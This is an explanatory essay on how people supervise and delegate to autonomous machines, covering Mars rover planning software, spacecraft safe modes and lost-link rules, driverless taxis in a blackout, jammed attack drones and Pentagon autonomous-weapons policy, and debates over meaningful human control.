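If each machine works independently for ten minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person could run eleven machines. But this assumes that the machines need help one at a time and that the operator always knows which one needs it. Cummings and Paul Mitchell added the time that vehicles spend waiting for a busy or unaware operator. In their 2008 simulation of uncrewed aircraft, this lowered the predicted number by up to 67 per cent, a reduction that would leave our operator with three machines instead of eleven. Most of the waiting occurred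 because the operator had lost track of the situation and did not realise that an aircraft needed attention.

### Does distance make harm easier?

Distance may also change what operators are willing to do. In 2004, Cummings argued that a weapon's computer interface can act as a "moral buffer" that lets people feel removed from the consequences of their decisions. The interface can hide what an attack does to people, and if software recommends the target, the operator may feel that the computer made the choice.

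Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s are the best-known evidence that people are less willing to harm someone who is physically close to them. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person what they believed were increasingly severe electric shocks. When the victim was in another room and they could hear him only when he pounded on the wall, 65 per cent gave the highest shock. When they could also hear his protests, 62.5 per cent did. The share fell to 40 per cent when he was in the same room and to 30 per cent when they had to press his hand onto the shock plate.

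The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh applied the idea to drones in a 2013 article on the moral epistemology of remote fighting. He accepts that fighting through a screen removes a barrier to killing, because it hides the opponent's vulnerable face and body. But he argues that surveillance technology can partly bring them back into view. A crew may watch a man for weeks, see him with his children and then receive an order to kill him. A bomber pilot is physically much closer to his targets but knows far less about them.

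Milgram's results give this argument limited support. The victim was never more than a room away, so the experiments varied how much the volunteers could perceive of him, as Coeckelbergh's view requires. But hearing his protests through a wall made almost no difference, while being in the room with him made a large one. Video of a distant person may be more like the voice through the wall. The volunteers also spent less than an hour with a stranger, so the experiments can't show how weeks of watching someone affect an operator.

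Studies of drone crews have mostly measured distress. In 2013, Jean Otto and Bryant Webber compared the medical records of 709 US Air Force drone pilots with those of 5,256 pilots of crewed aircraft. They found that 8.2 per cent of the drone pilots and 6.0 per cent of the others had received a mental health diagnosis or counselling. After they adjusted for differences such as age and number of deployments, the rates were similar. In a 2014 article, Wayne Chappelle and colleagues found that 4.3 per cent of the 1,084 Air Force drone operators they surveyed reported symptoms meeting the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder. They put the rate among military personnel returning from deployment at 10 to 18 per cent.

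These numbers are evidence against the idea that crews treat killing like a video game, but they don't settle whether distance makes killing easier, because how much people suffer afterwards may not reflect how readily they fired. The distress may also have other causes. In another survey by Chappelle's group, operators named understaffing, extra duties, rotating shifts and long hours as their main sources of stress. A better test would compare how often crews refuse or question an attack after watching the target for different lengths of time.

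Coeckelbergh's argument also depends on having a link that can carry detailed video for weeks and someone to watch it. An operator who receives only a label and a request for approval cannot get to know the target. The part of Cummings's moral buffer that comes from automation does not depend on distance. A person who approves a computer's recommendation may feel that the computer made the decision, even if the target is across the street. She may still take the blame, as a moral crumple zone.

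## How do people direct machines they cannot steer in real time?

Engineers have directed Mars rovers through a form of supervisory control since 1997 and have gradually let the rovers make more decisions. Perseverance's daily routine shows which decisions engineers still make.

### One day on Mars

A Martian day, or sol, lasts about 24 hours and 40 minutes. The team at JPL starts each plan from the data the rover sent after the previous one. Scientists choose which rocks to examine and with which instruments, and the rover's human drivers choose the waypoints. The team also sets when each activity may run, its priority, and which activities must come before it. Planning a single sol takes less than six hours on average, according to *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering* (Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues, 2025).

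Engineers simulate the plan and send it to the rover on Mars, where a program called On Board Planner turns it into a timetable. The program decides when the rover wakes and sleeps, when to warm its motors and instruments, and when each activity starts. It revises the timetable every hour while the rover is awake, and whenever an activity fails or ends much earlier or later than expected. During a drive, the rover's AutoNav software picks the path between waypoints.

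The rover reports which activities ran, when they ran and whether they succeeded, and sends its pictures and measurements. Engineers use these reports to reconstruct the sol and plan the next one. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) counts 384 plans covering 656 sols between October 2023 and September 2025. The onboard program ran its scheduler 10,688 times, or about 28 times for every plan people sent.

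### From timed commands to goals with limits

For more than two years after Perseverance landed in February 2021, the ground team set the times of its activities in advance (Chien, Francis and Gaines, 2026, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*). All earlier Mars rovers followed similar timed lists, which also fixed the order of activities, the heating and the sleep periods.

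Planners on Earth cannot know exactly how long a rover's activity will take or how cold a motor will be when it starts. Suppose a rover has three jobs that usually take 40 minutes each but may take 60. A schedule with fixed start times must allow 60 minutes for each, so the rover stays awake for three hours and usually wastes one of them. If it can start each job when the previous one ends, it can usually sleep after two hours. *In OBP We Trust* (Parjan and Gaines, 2024) cites a study of NASA's Curiosity rover in which activities took, on average, 28 per cent less time than planners had allowed.

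On October 5, 2023, the team began sending goals with limits instead of timed commands, a method called goal-based commanding. For example, the team might command the rover to drive to a certain waypoint once it has stowed its arm, starting between 11:00 and 13:00 rather than at a set time such as 12:10.

| Decision | Under timed commands | Now | Reason for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to study and which waypoints to use | People | People | It has mostly stayed on Earth |
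| Path between waypoints | People or AutoNav | Mostly AutoNav | Orbital images miss small rocks, and a reply from Earth comes too late |
| When an activity starts | People | On Board Planner, within set times | Activities run long or short |
| When to heat a motor or instrument | People | On Board Planner | Temperatures differ from the forecast |
| When to wake and sleep | People | On Board Planner | Staying awake drains the battery |
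| Whether to run an optional activity | People | On Board Planner | Only the rover can tell in time how much energy is left |

The rover also sometimes makes a small choice about what to study. Scientists can let another program, AEGIS, pick a rock for closer measurement using criteria they have set.

AutoNav has the longest record of these programs. On October 11, 2026, Perseverance reached 45.22 kilometres and broke the off-world driving record, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Sets Off-World Record for Total Distance Driven* (2026). Perseverance used AutoNav to evaluate the terrain for more than 90 per cent of that distance, compared with about 5 per cent for Spirit and Opportunity, and covered up to 412 metres in a single sol. It took five and a half years to drive as far as Opportunity had in almost 15. AutoNav explains only part of that difference, since Opportunity ran on solar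 power and had to save energy in winter.

The gains from On Board Planner are smaller. It has raised the rover's science productivity by more than 10 per cent, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover’s productivity* (2026). In what Chien calls an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 per cent to the rover's direct activities. One activity, filming dust devils, ran two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them.

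### Remote Agent

NASA had tried a more ambitious version 24 years earlier on Deep Space 1, a probe launched in October 1998 to test new technologies. People gave high-level goals to a set of programs on board called Remote Agent, which worked out the detailed plan using information about the spacecraft, according to SpaceDaily's *Truckin With Hal In Deep Space* (1999). *Remote Agent Experiment*, by Benard, Dorais and colleagues, dates the flight test to May 17–21, 1999.

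One part of Remote Agent, the Planner, wrote the plan, and another, the Executive, carried it out. If the Executive could not fix a problem itself, it requested a new plan from the Planner that would still achieve the goals. If the problem was too serious, Remote Agent stopped trying to fix it and waited for help from Earth, according to JPL's *Computer Program Assumes Spacecraft Command*.

Remote Agent took control at 11 a.m. Pacific time on a Monday and handled a simulated instrument failure. At seven the next morning, the team noticed that it had not shut down the ion engine when it should have, though the spacecraft was safe. SpaceDaily reported that the part of the software that issued commands had stopped, but other parts were still running, so the software appeared active.

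The cause was a deadlock, in which part of a program waits for a signal that never comes. Such errors can depend on tiny differences in timing, so a program may pass many tests before one appears. *Formal Analysis of the Remote Agent Before and After Flight* describes how Havelund, Lowry and colleagues had examined an early version of the software with a model checker, a tool that systematically explores the possible orders of events. They found five errors of this general kind, and the developers acknowledged that testing would not have found them. The deadlock in flight had the same form as one of the five, but it was in a neighbouring part of the program that the team had not analysed.

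After a shorter run at the end of the week, JPL announced that the experiment had met all its objectives. That was a fair claim for a technology test, but a mission that depended on the software would have had a serious problem after 20 hours. Engineers remained cautious about on-board scheduling. According to Hazelrig and colleagues, a proposal to put a scheduler on Spirit and Opportunity failed to win approval in 2007, and NASA considered one for Curiosity but left it out.

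### Decisions that cannot wait

NASA has to delegate a Mars landing to the spacecraft. Perseverance took about seven minutes to get from the top of the atmosphere to the ground on February 18, 2021, while its radio signals took more than 11 minutes to reach Earth. When engineers heard that it had entered the atmosphere, it had already been on the ground for about four minutes. On the way down, the rover photographed the terrain, matched the pictures to an on-board map and steered towards a safe spot. People had made the map from orbital images and marked the hazards on it, so they had decided in advance what counted as safe.

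NASA's DART probe had a much shorter signal delay, about 37 seconds each way, when it deliberately hit the asteroid Dimorphos on September 26, 2022. But Dimorphos is only some 160 metres wide, and DART's camera could not tell it apart from its larger companion until about an hour before impact. DART was approaching at about six kilometres per second, so it travelled some 450 kilometres in the time it took a picture to reach Earth and a command to return. People had chosen the target years earlier, but navigation software steered the probe for the last four hours because the information needed to hit Dimorphos would arrive too late for people to use.

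### A route planned by a generative AI model

For the AI-planned Mars drives of December 2025, a machine on Earth, rather than people, chose the waypoints. According to JPL, Claude analysed orbital pictures and ground-slope data, identified features such as bedrock, boulder fields and sand ripples, and produced a continuous path with waypoints.

Before sending the commands, engineers ran them through a virtual replica of the rover and checked more than 500,000 telemetry variables, the values that a spacecraft reports about itself. JPL says the AI used the same imagery that human planners use. But Anthropic reports that drivers adjusted one stretch of the route after looking at ground-level pictures that the model had not been given, which showed sand ripples more clearly. Perseverance then drove 210 metres on the first day and 246 on the second.

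These drives tested the model together with the people who checked it, and two successes are weak evidence of how often that combination would fail. Even if each drive had a 78 per cent chance of going wrong, both would succeed about one time in twenty. The drives show that a generative model's route can go through the mission's usual checks and work on Mars.

The motive was mainly to save work, since an AI on Earth faces the same signal delay as human planners. Engineers estimated that the method could cut route-planning time by about half, R&D World reported. NASA's account of the driving record in October 2026 instead describes progress on the rover's own software. The newest version makes Perseverance steer less and roll more, and lets it check its position against orbital maps during a drive. Engineers next want to deal with camera glare, which makes them park the rover by mid-afternoon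 when it is driving towards the Sun. People on Earth still select the waypoints, according to NASA's account.

### What people need in order to delegate

A machine that works alone must be able to test whether it has achieved a goal. On Board Planner cannot use a goal like "explore the area thoroughly" because it has no test for thoroughness. It can test whether an activity has finished, succeeded, or been left out of the timetable. Suppose a rover must stow its arm, drive, and then photograph its surroundings. The drive should require that the arm is safely stowed, but the photographs should require only that the drive has finished or been left out of the timetable. Then, if stowing fails, the rover stays put and still takes its pictures. If the photographs required a successful drive, the team would lose the whole afternoon's work.

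Parjan and Gaines ran a test like this with a chain of dummy activities. When one failed, the software dropped the activity that depended on its success and went ahead with the later ones. They also tested plans that refer to an activity the rover has no record of. The software treats any such condition as false, even one requiring that the unknown activity has *not* run. This kind of mistake in a plan may therefore stop an activity that could have gone ahead, but it will not start one by accident.

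A testable goal without limits can be dangerous, because a rover told to drive as far as possible could empty its battery. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* (Waldram, 2025) reports that the team does not let the charge fall below 40 per cent, and that separate commands can end a drive if the battery gets too low. It helps that these commands do not rely on the program that scheduled the drive. But a limit works only if the measurement behind it is accurate, as with the Martian digger's one-metre rule.

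Simulation lets people find such problems while they can still correct them. Before the On Board Planner took over, engineers tested it against 154 requirements and reran adapted versions of real plans from the rover's sols 100 to 600. They found and resolved 57 anomalies, including several critical ones in how the software managed heating. Some needed new software, and others needed only a new operating rule. Without these tests, the team would have discovered at least some of the problems on Mars, through a damaged instrument or a lost sol.

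No team can simulate every way a rover's day might go. Perseverance carries out about 18 activities a sol, and if each could independently run or drop out, there would be more than 260,000 possible combinations, even with the order fixed. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the team first considered simulating many possible outcomes, but settled for simulating the most likely one and reacting to real problems. This is reasonable because the plans limit how far the rover can depart from what the team expects. The team does not allow it to choose between a day of driving and a day of drilling, for example. Limiting the rover's choices therefore makes simulation more useful as well as making the rover safer.

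After each plan, people need to find out why the machine did what it did. According to *Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (2020), engineers on Earth use a scheduler with the same core algorithm as the one on the Perseverance rover, so they can both predict a timetable and reconstruct one afterwards. Drivers can also replay a drive to see why the rover chose one path over the others, according to JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars*. If the rover skipped a measurement and left no record of why, the team could not tell whether it had responded sensibly to the cold or had a software fault, and might repeat the mistake the next day.

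A record has to include more than the machine's own account of its health. The Remote Agent software looked active during the deadlock, but the team discovered the problem because the engine was still running when it should have been off. The language model that planned the December drives is a harder case because its explanation of a route may not describe how it arrived at that route. JPL could check the commands themselves, which is enough for a short drive between known points but would be less reassuring for a plan with consequences too complex to simulate.

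People also have to renew the machine's authority regularly, or it will go on pursuing goals they no longer have. Perseverance's plans cover 1.7 sols on average, so the team has to decide again every day or two what it wants the rover to do. The team started by granting authority for much shorter periods. In a 2023 trial, the On Board Planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes, using dummy activities that moved nothing. A later trial added sleep, heating and communication windows, and another let the planner run real activities for a whole sol. The planner took over daily operations only after these trials.

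The team also agreed in advance on reasons to go back to timed commands, including planning shifts that stayed too long and any odd behaviour in the heating. It has not yet had to go back in ordinary operations, although it still uses timed commands for software updates and when the rover is in safe mode, a protective state in which it waits for instructions. The team also used timed commands, which give the rover the least discretion, from November 8 to December 1, 2023, when Mars was behind the Sun and people had the least chance to correct the rover.

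### Does more autonomy mean less control?

On Board Planner now produces some 28 timetables for each plan people make, so people clearly lost control when it took over, if control is measured by the number of decisions. Some scientists apparently worried about this. When the team presented the system to them, it stressed that "YOU still control when your activities are allowed to happen".

With the timed list, people had to make many decisions without much of the information they needed. An engineer who ordered 40 minutes of heating was guessing the temperature on Mars many hours later. If the guess was wrong, the rover carried out the order anyway and wasted energy that the scientists wanted for something else. On Board Planner can heat the motor for as long as it needs and use the energy it saves for an activity that the scientists marked as optional. In terms of the tracking condition,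 the rover now responds better to both its surroundings and what people want from it.

The failure record is also evidence against the simple claim that autonomy reduces control. Between October 2023 and early 2025, the mission logged 159 reports of unexpected events, 25 of them about the new planning method. Waldram reports that six involved failed activities and that the team caught far more of the problems on Earth than on the rover. These figures come from the people who built and run the system, and don't show how many problems timed commands would have caused over the same sols. But if the team had been losing control, it would probably have gone back to timed commands at least once.

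The claim is stronger when people no longer understand the machine. Hazelrig and colleagues admit that the system uses three different models of the rover's power, which nobody has reconciled, and that hidden workarounds can make it seem as if the rover "doesn't obey the laws of physics". The software's simplicity also surprises experienced operators. It places activities in order of priority and never goes back to look for a better arrangement, partly because it runs on a 133-megahertz processor. Keeping control depended partly on teaching staff what to expect. More than 150 of them took a training course before the change, and for about six months a specialist sat in on planning to explain what the software would do.

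Delegation can also become difficult to reverse. On Board Planner allows some plans that would exceed the rover's power limits under timed commands, and its advantage will grow as the rover's nuclear power source weakens. The team can still return to timed commands, but the longer it waits, the more science it would have to give up. By early 2025, the planner no longer had a development or testing team, though several people who had done that work were still on the mission. If they leave, JPL will still have the authority to change the software but may have fewer people who know how.

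## What should a machine do when it loses contact?

Perseverance could stand still for a month while Mars was behind the Sun because a parked rover harms nobody and its nuclear power source keeps it warm. An airliner whose radio fails has to keep flying until it can land. In both cases, people have to decide beforehand what the machine should do during link loss (an interruption in communication with its operators), because they can't send it new instructions then. Designers have five main options.

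| Response | Example | When it works |
|---|---|---|
| Stop | A rover parks | Standing still does no harm |
| Hold | A drone circles where it is | Contact returns before the fuel runs out |
| Return | A drone flies back to its launch point | It can still find its way, and the way is clear |
| Finish the task | An airliner flies on to its destination | The task is still the right one by the time it ends |
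| Go on with wider powers | A missile searches for its own target | Its likely mistakes would do less harm than waiting |

The right response depends largely on whether the machine has a safe state, a condition it can enter by itself and hold without harm until people can decide what it should do. A rover is in a safe state when it is parked. An airliner in cloud has no safe state until it lands, so American rules require a pilot who loses radio contact to keep to the route that controllers last assigned. This works because the controllers know the rule and can keep other aircraft out of the way.

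The choice also depends on how much harm waiting does, which is hard to judge because the machine can't predict how long the silence will last. Suppose waiting does harm at a rate of *c* per hour, and acting without contact does harm *H* on average. If the silence will last *L* hours, the machine should wait when *cL* is less than *H* and otherwise act at once. If *L* is unknown, the machine can wait *H*/*c* hours and then act. If contact returns before then, waiting was the right choice. If it doesn't, waiting and acting each do harm *H*, which adds up to twice the harm of acting at once. This rule therefore never does more than twice the harm of the best choice with *L* known in advance. Computer scientists call this the ski-rental problem, after a skier who has to decide when to stop renting skis and buy a pair.

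The result holds only if *c* includes everybody's losses. When a rover waits, its own scientists lose the time, but when a driverless taxi waits in the road, most of the losses fall on the people behind it. A company that counted only its own losses would therefore make its cars wait too long.

### Safe mode and the command-loss timer

A spacecraft coasting through space usually has a safe state, which engineers call safe mode. The details differ between missions, but the usual sequence is as follows:

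1. Software on board detects a reading outside its limits, such as a low battery voltage, or a computer that has stopped responding.
2. It halts the planned activities, turns off equipment the spacecraft can do without, and switches to a backup computer if necessary.
3. It turns the solar panels towards the Sun, if the spacecraft has them, and keeps the equipment warm.
4. It transmits a slow, simple signal that Earth can pick up even if the antenna points badly, and waits for commands.

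The data rate can be very low. JPL's *Orbiter Puts Itself Into Precautionary Mode* describes a Mars orbiter that rebooted unexpectedly and fell back to 40 bits per second. At that rate, a million-bit picture would take almost seven hours to send. Engineers then commanded the orbiter to increase the rate more than 10,000-fold.

NASA's New Horizons probe went silent on July 4, 2015, ten days before its Pluto flyby. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *The lost 81 minutes. Is New Horizons spacecraft ready for Pluto flyby?*, contact returned after 81 minutes and the probe reported that it was in safe mode. Engineers found that its main computer had become overloaded while compressing data and storing the flyby commands at the same time. The software had switched to the backup computer. Each exchange with Earth took 8.8 hours, which left time for about 27 before the flyby. The team restored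 normal operations within three days.

Waiting for Earth did little harm on July 4, but on July 14 it would have defeated the mission's main purpose, because the probe could not turn round and try again. The team therefore changed the fault response for the days around the flyby, so that the software would try to fix a fault and rejoin the schedule without waiting for Earth.

Safe mode does not help a spacecraft that seems healthy but cannot receive commands. Engineers handle this case with a command-loss timer, which restarts whenever a command arrives. If the timer runs out, the software treats the silence as a sign that something on board has failed, and resets the computer or tries a backup receiver. On NASA's solar probes STEREO-A and STEREO-B, 72 hours without a command triggered a complete reset. By the ski-rental rule, that setting makes sense if the expected harm from a reset is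 about equal to the harm from three days without contact.

The timer became a problem when NASA had to plan for a long silence. Each probe was due to spend about three months behind the Sun in 2015, and engineers could not change the timer, so it would reset even a healthy spacecraft about thirty times. They tested the timer beforehand by deliberately sending nothing. According to *Hello, STEREO-B! NASA Regains Contact with Long-Lost Sun Probe*, STEREO-A reset, found its guide stars and signalled Earth as planned.

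STEREO-B reset on October 1, 2014, and its signal soon faded. A failed sensor had probably indicated a spin that wasn't happening, and the spacecraft set itself spinning by correcting for it. NASA regained contact on August 21, 2016, almost 23 months later. A NASA mission report (2016) describes the probe as rotating slowly, about twice as far from Earth as the Sun is. That first recovery attempt ended on September 23, and NASA stopped trying in 2018.

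A safe state therefore depends on the sensors and software that the machine uses to reach it, and on what people do next. Errors in new commands repeatedly sent SOHO, another solar observatory, into safe mode in 1998, according to ASK Magazine's *Million Mile Rescue* (2013). It entered safe mode for the fifth time on the evening of June 24, and the team lost all contact within hours.

### When stopping blocks the road

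Unlike a parked rover, a car that stops in the road can block other people. On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected up to 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Videos showed several of Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

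The cars' rule was to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also send a person a request to confirm that it has made the safest choice. The fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but a sudden spike in requests created a backlog. Waymo acknowledges that slow replies sometimes added to the congestion.

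A calculation with invented numbers shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose a company has 800 cars and 20 helpers, who can each answer two requests a minute, or 40 in all. If each car needs help once every 40 minutes of driving, 20 requests arrive a minute and the helpers keep up easily. Then a blackout makes each car need help every five minutes of driving. The helpers can still answer only 40 requests a minute, so each car gets an answer once every 20 minutes and stands still for about 15 of them.

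In this example, Olsen and Goodrich's estimate of how many cars one person can handle falls from 81 to 11, but each helper still has 40. Even 11 is too high, because in a blackout all the cars need help at once. A stalled car whose helper is busy for 15 minutes gets no more help in that time than if its link were broken.

Waymo eventually paused its service, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. It says it introduced the confirmation requests out of caution when it had fewer cars, and that it is now giving cars more information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". In the table's terms, the company has moved from stopping towards wider powers. This will shorten the queue, but it also removes a check at junctions that are more confusing than usual. Waymo's account omits the number of stalled cars and how long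 they waited, so we cannot tell whether more helpers would have been enough.

The city had little direct influence over the cars. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* reports that Waymo's co-chief executive was in contact with Mayor Daniel Lurie during the power cut. The drivers stuck behind the cars had nobody to call who could move them.

Pulling over isn't always safe either. In October 2023, also in San Francisco, a driverless car from a rival company, Cruise, hit a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. It stopped, but its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, so it then tried to pull out of traffic and dragged her about six metres. Like the Martian digger, the car failed to track the most important fact, that a person was under it.

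### Jamming in Ukraine

Nobody in San Francisco wanted the cars to lose contact with their helpers, but in war an opponent has every reason to cut the link. The pilot of a small attack drone watches its video and steers it by radio, and a jammer drowns out these signals with stronger ones on the same frequencies. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, identifies the radio link as the critical weakness of today's uncrewed systems. Most drones that lose the link crash or drift off course. Since drones now carry out roughly 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides, jamming can disable much of an army's firepower.

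Both sides have responded partly by protecting the link. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot affect, so the pilot can stay in control until the end of the flight. But the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

The other response is to let the drone finish the attack without the pilot. In the simplest version, the pilot picks a target on the screen and software keeps the drone flying towards it if the picture disappears. Kateryna Bondar, who co-wrote the CSIS analysis, estimated in March 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. These figures are rough, because the makers want to sell their drones and nobody runs controlled trials at the front. Even a much smaller gain would explain the demand.

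CSIS reports that software that recognises targets and helps with navigation was routine in Ukraine by mid-2026, and that Russia had gone furthest towards autonomy with a drone called the V2U. CSIS is inconsistent about how far Russia had gone. It says that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself, but later says that Russia is already fielding "fully autonomous systems". The evidence is therefore stronger for software that completes a human's attack than for drones that reliably choose their own targets.

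Jamming creates pressure to let a machine go from finishing a task to using wider powers. A drone that has lost both its pilot and its target can either crash or search for something else to hit. To an army short of drones, crashing looks like waste. But a drone that searches for a new target is using wider powers when nobody can correct it.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States once had a written rule against this step, in the first version of Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon policy that set the standard of human judgment. That version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), applied the rule to semi-autonomous weapons, which attack only targets that an operator has selected. If such a weapon was on an uncrewed platform and its communications failed or deteriorated, it was not allowed to select and attack targets that an authorised person had not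 already selected. For example, a drone could finish its attack on the tank its pilot had picked, but could not go on to find another.

That clause is no longer in force. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the whole directive on January 25, 2023. It has no rule specifically about lost communications, but it addresses the problem indirectly through its review rules. Scharre (2023) notes in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* that any autonomous mode now brings a weapon under these rules, and a drone meant to look for its own targets when the link fails has such a mode. Senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development and again before its first operational use, unless an exception applies. The practical change is smaller than it looks, because the 2012 version also let senior officials approve weapons that fell outside the clause.

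The 2023 directive also requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their attacks within the time and area that commanders intended. A weapon that cannot do so must end the attack or obtain further input from its operator. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, class the 2012 version of this requirement as direct control rather than control through design. A weapon that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so it must end the attack, and whether it does depends entirely on its design.

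A weapon that can stay within its limits may continue operating without contact. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes a future missile that searches for a target after launch, where communications do not work and nobody can overrule it. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, considers this acceptable because a commander authorised the use of force and an operator launched the missile. He stresses that the directive bans no type of autonomous weapon and does not require a human in the loop.

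The directive binds the US Defense Department, including the armed services, when it develops or uses autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including guided munitions that can select targets automatically. It does not cover unarmed drones, mines, cyber capabilities, or munitions that an operator guides by hand. Some defensive weapons that shoot at objects such as incoming missiles are exempt from the senior review if an operator supervises them. Scharre, who led the drafting of the first version, points out that the 2012 exemption applied only where people were with the weapon and could shut it down by hand. Since 2023, the operator has been allowed to supervise from elsewhere over a network. If that network fails, the weapon may have no supervisor, so the lack of a rule for lost communications matters more for these weapons now than it would have in 2012.

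A new version may be on its way. In March 2026, the Congressional Research Service (2026) listed the January 2023 text as the most recent. On June 5, a presidential memorandum ordered an update within 90 days, by September 3. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary with concerns about a rapid update and asked how the Pentagon would limit the risks if it shortened testing or reduced the room for human judgment (Gallego (2026)). The update was still pending on July 24, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. The 2023 text is the latest on the Pentagon's directives website.

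### Letters of last resort

Britain has had at least one submarine with nuclear missiles on patrol at almost all times since 1969. The crew listens for messages but avoids transmitting, because a signal could give away the boat's position. Each new prime minister handwrites a letter to the commander of each of the four submarines. The letter stays in a safe on board, and the commander may open it only if an attack has destroyed the British government and killed both the prime minister and the person chosen to decide in the prime minister's place.

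The letters are secret, and officials destroy them unread when the prime minister leaves office. The options people usually mention are to retaliate, hold fire, let the commander decide, or put the boat under an ally's command. A machine that loses contact has similar options, but the submarine has a crew who can think about the order before carrying it out.

The letter covers what a submarine commander should do if the government has gone, but the commander first has to establish that it has. According to the historian Peter Hennessy, the checks include whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. When a spacecraft's command-loss timer runs out, its software responds as if the spacecraft's own equipment has failed. This is sensible because a broken receiver is far more likely than the disappearance of everyone on Earth. The commander, however, has to rule out a broken receiver before concluding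 that the government has gone, because a mistake could start a nuclear war.

Secrecy also protects the arrangement. An army can jam a hundred enemy drones, see what they do, and plan around it, but nobody can test a letter of last resort this way. An enemy who destroyed London therefore could not count on preventing the submarine from firing. Whether an instruction from a dead prime minister counts as human control is a separate moral question.

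### Halt or carry on

Anyone who cuts the link can disable a machine that halts without one. But if the machine carries on, its owners cannot recall it, even if they have agreed to a ceasefire or noticed that the target is a school. Levels L3 and L4 in Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme pose the same dilemma.

Designers can soften the choice by allowing a machine to do some things without a link but not others. A drone might continue to navigate and avoid obstacles but not begin an attack. This preserves the drone, but an opponent can still prevent an attack by jamming the link.

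They can also let the machine's authority expire. A Hague convention of 1907 bans drifting contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them loses control of them. It also bans torpedoes that remain dangerous after missing their targets. These weapons could not receive orders, so the negotiators limited how long they could do harm. The 2023 directive's limits on time and area follow the same principle. But a mine can still sink a neutral ship before it becomes harmless, and an opponent who knows when a weapon's authority expires can jam the link until then.

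## Do instructions given in advance count as human control?

A submarine commander opens a letter of last resort when the person who wrote it is dead. The order still comes from a human, but the writer cannot learn what has happened since or withdraw it. Remote autonomous systems also act on orders that nobody can change while the systems are out of contact, and they usually have no crew to reconsider those orders.

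Philosophers, armed forces and governments disagree about whether instructions given in advance amount to meaningful human control. Almost everyone accepts that a person has to start the machine and should know what it can do, but they disagree about what control requires after launch. Some hold that a machine is under control only while somebody can find out what it is doing and stop or redirect it in time, which by definition excludes every off-the-loop machine. Others hold that limits set before launch can be enough, depending on how good they are, even if nobody can reach the machine until its mission is over.

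### Wood's thermostat

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2026) defends limits set in advance as a form of human control. He imagines setting the thermostat in his office. It then turns the heating and cooling on and off without further input from him, but he says that he controls the temperature because the adjustments carry out his intention.

Suppose a colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is cold. Wood has a moral reason to raise the temperature, but his thermostat cannot respond to that reason, so on his reading it fails the tracking condition. Wood thinks he clearly controls his thermostat, so he concludes that the condition is too strict.

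In Wood's harder version of the example, a smart thermostat learns how warm its owner feels, and the owner can change its settings only early in the morning. On the day of the visit he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room and his colleague suffers. Wood says that the owner was still in control and merely failed in a duty, perhaps because he forgot. He adds that international law nowhere requires weapons to track reasons, since weapons only execute processes and do not make decisions.

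The ordinary thermostat is a weak counterexample, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the tracking condition to people and machines together. An owner who turns up the heat for his colleague supplies the response that the device lacks. The thermostat that can be set only in the morning is a better test, but Wood's verdict on it depends on the owner having known about the visit. If the colleague turns up unannounced at noon, the owner hasn't forgotten anything, but the room still makes his colleague ill. The owner no longer controls the temperature, even though he controlled the setting that morning. People who send a machine out of contact are in the same position until it comes back.

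### Limits set before launch

Wood borrows a distinction from Sean Welsh, another writer on autonomous weapons. In the "policy loop", people define the rules a weapon will follow, and in the "firing loop", the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that meaningful control requires people only in the policy loop.

People can limit a weapon in advance in many ways. A weapon with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away, and one that carries a single grenade cannot bring down a large building. Users can program a weapon to switch itself off after an hour. They can also choose where and when it operates, which sensor readings must match before it fires, and which markings identify things it must never strike.

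Wood's main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car, but not from a bulldozer or a large farm vehicle. A commander who knows this can keep it away from building sites and farmland, or use it at night, when farmers are unlikely to be out. Wood compares her to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building that enemies are shooting from. The grenade cannot distinguish soldiers from civilians, so the soldier has to consider the danger to civilians before throwing it.

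If the weapon destroys a bulldozer anyway, Wood still considers it under meaningful human control, because the commander knew this could happen and went ahead. He separates control over a weapon from control over outcomes. A man who fires blindly into the air does not control where each bullet lands, but he controls his gun and is using it criminally. Wood argues that if losing control of the outcome meant losing control of the weapon, a gust of wind would be enough to make a shooter lose control of his gun.

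He also rejects Article 36's demand for human control over individual attacks if it means that somebody must be involved in each one. He calls this a "ban in disguise", because it would rule out missile defences that armed forces have used for decades.

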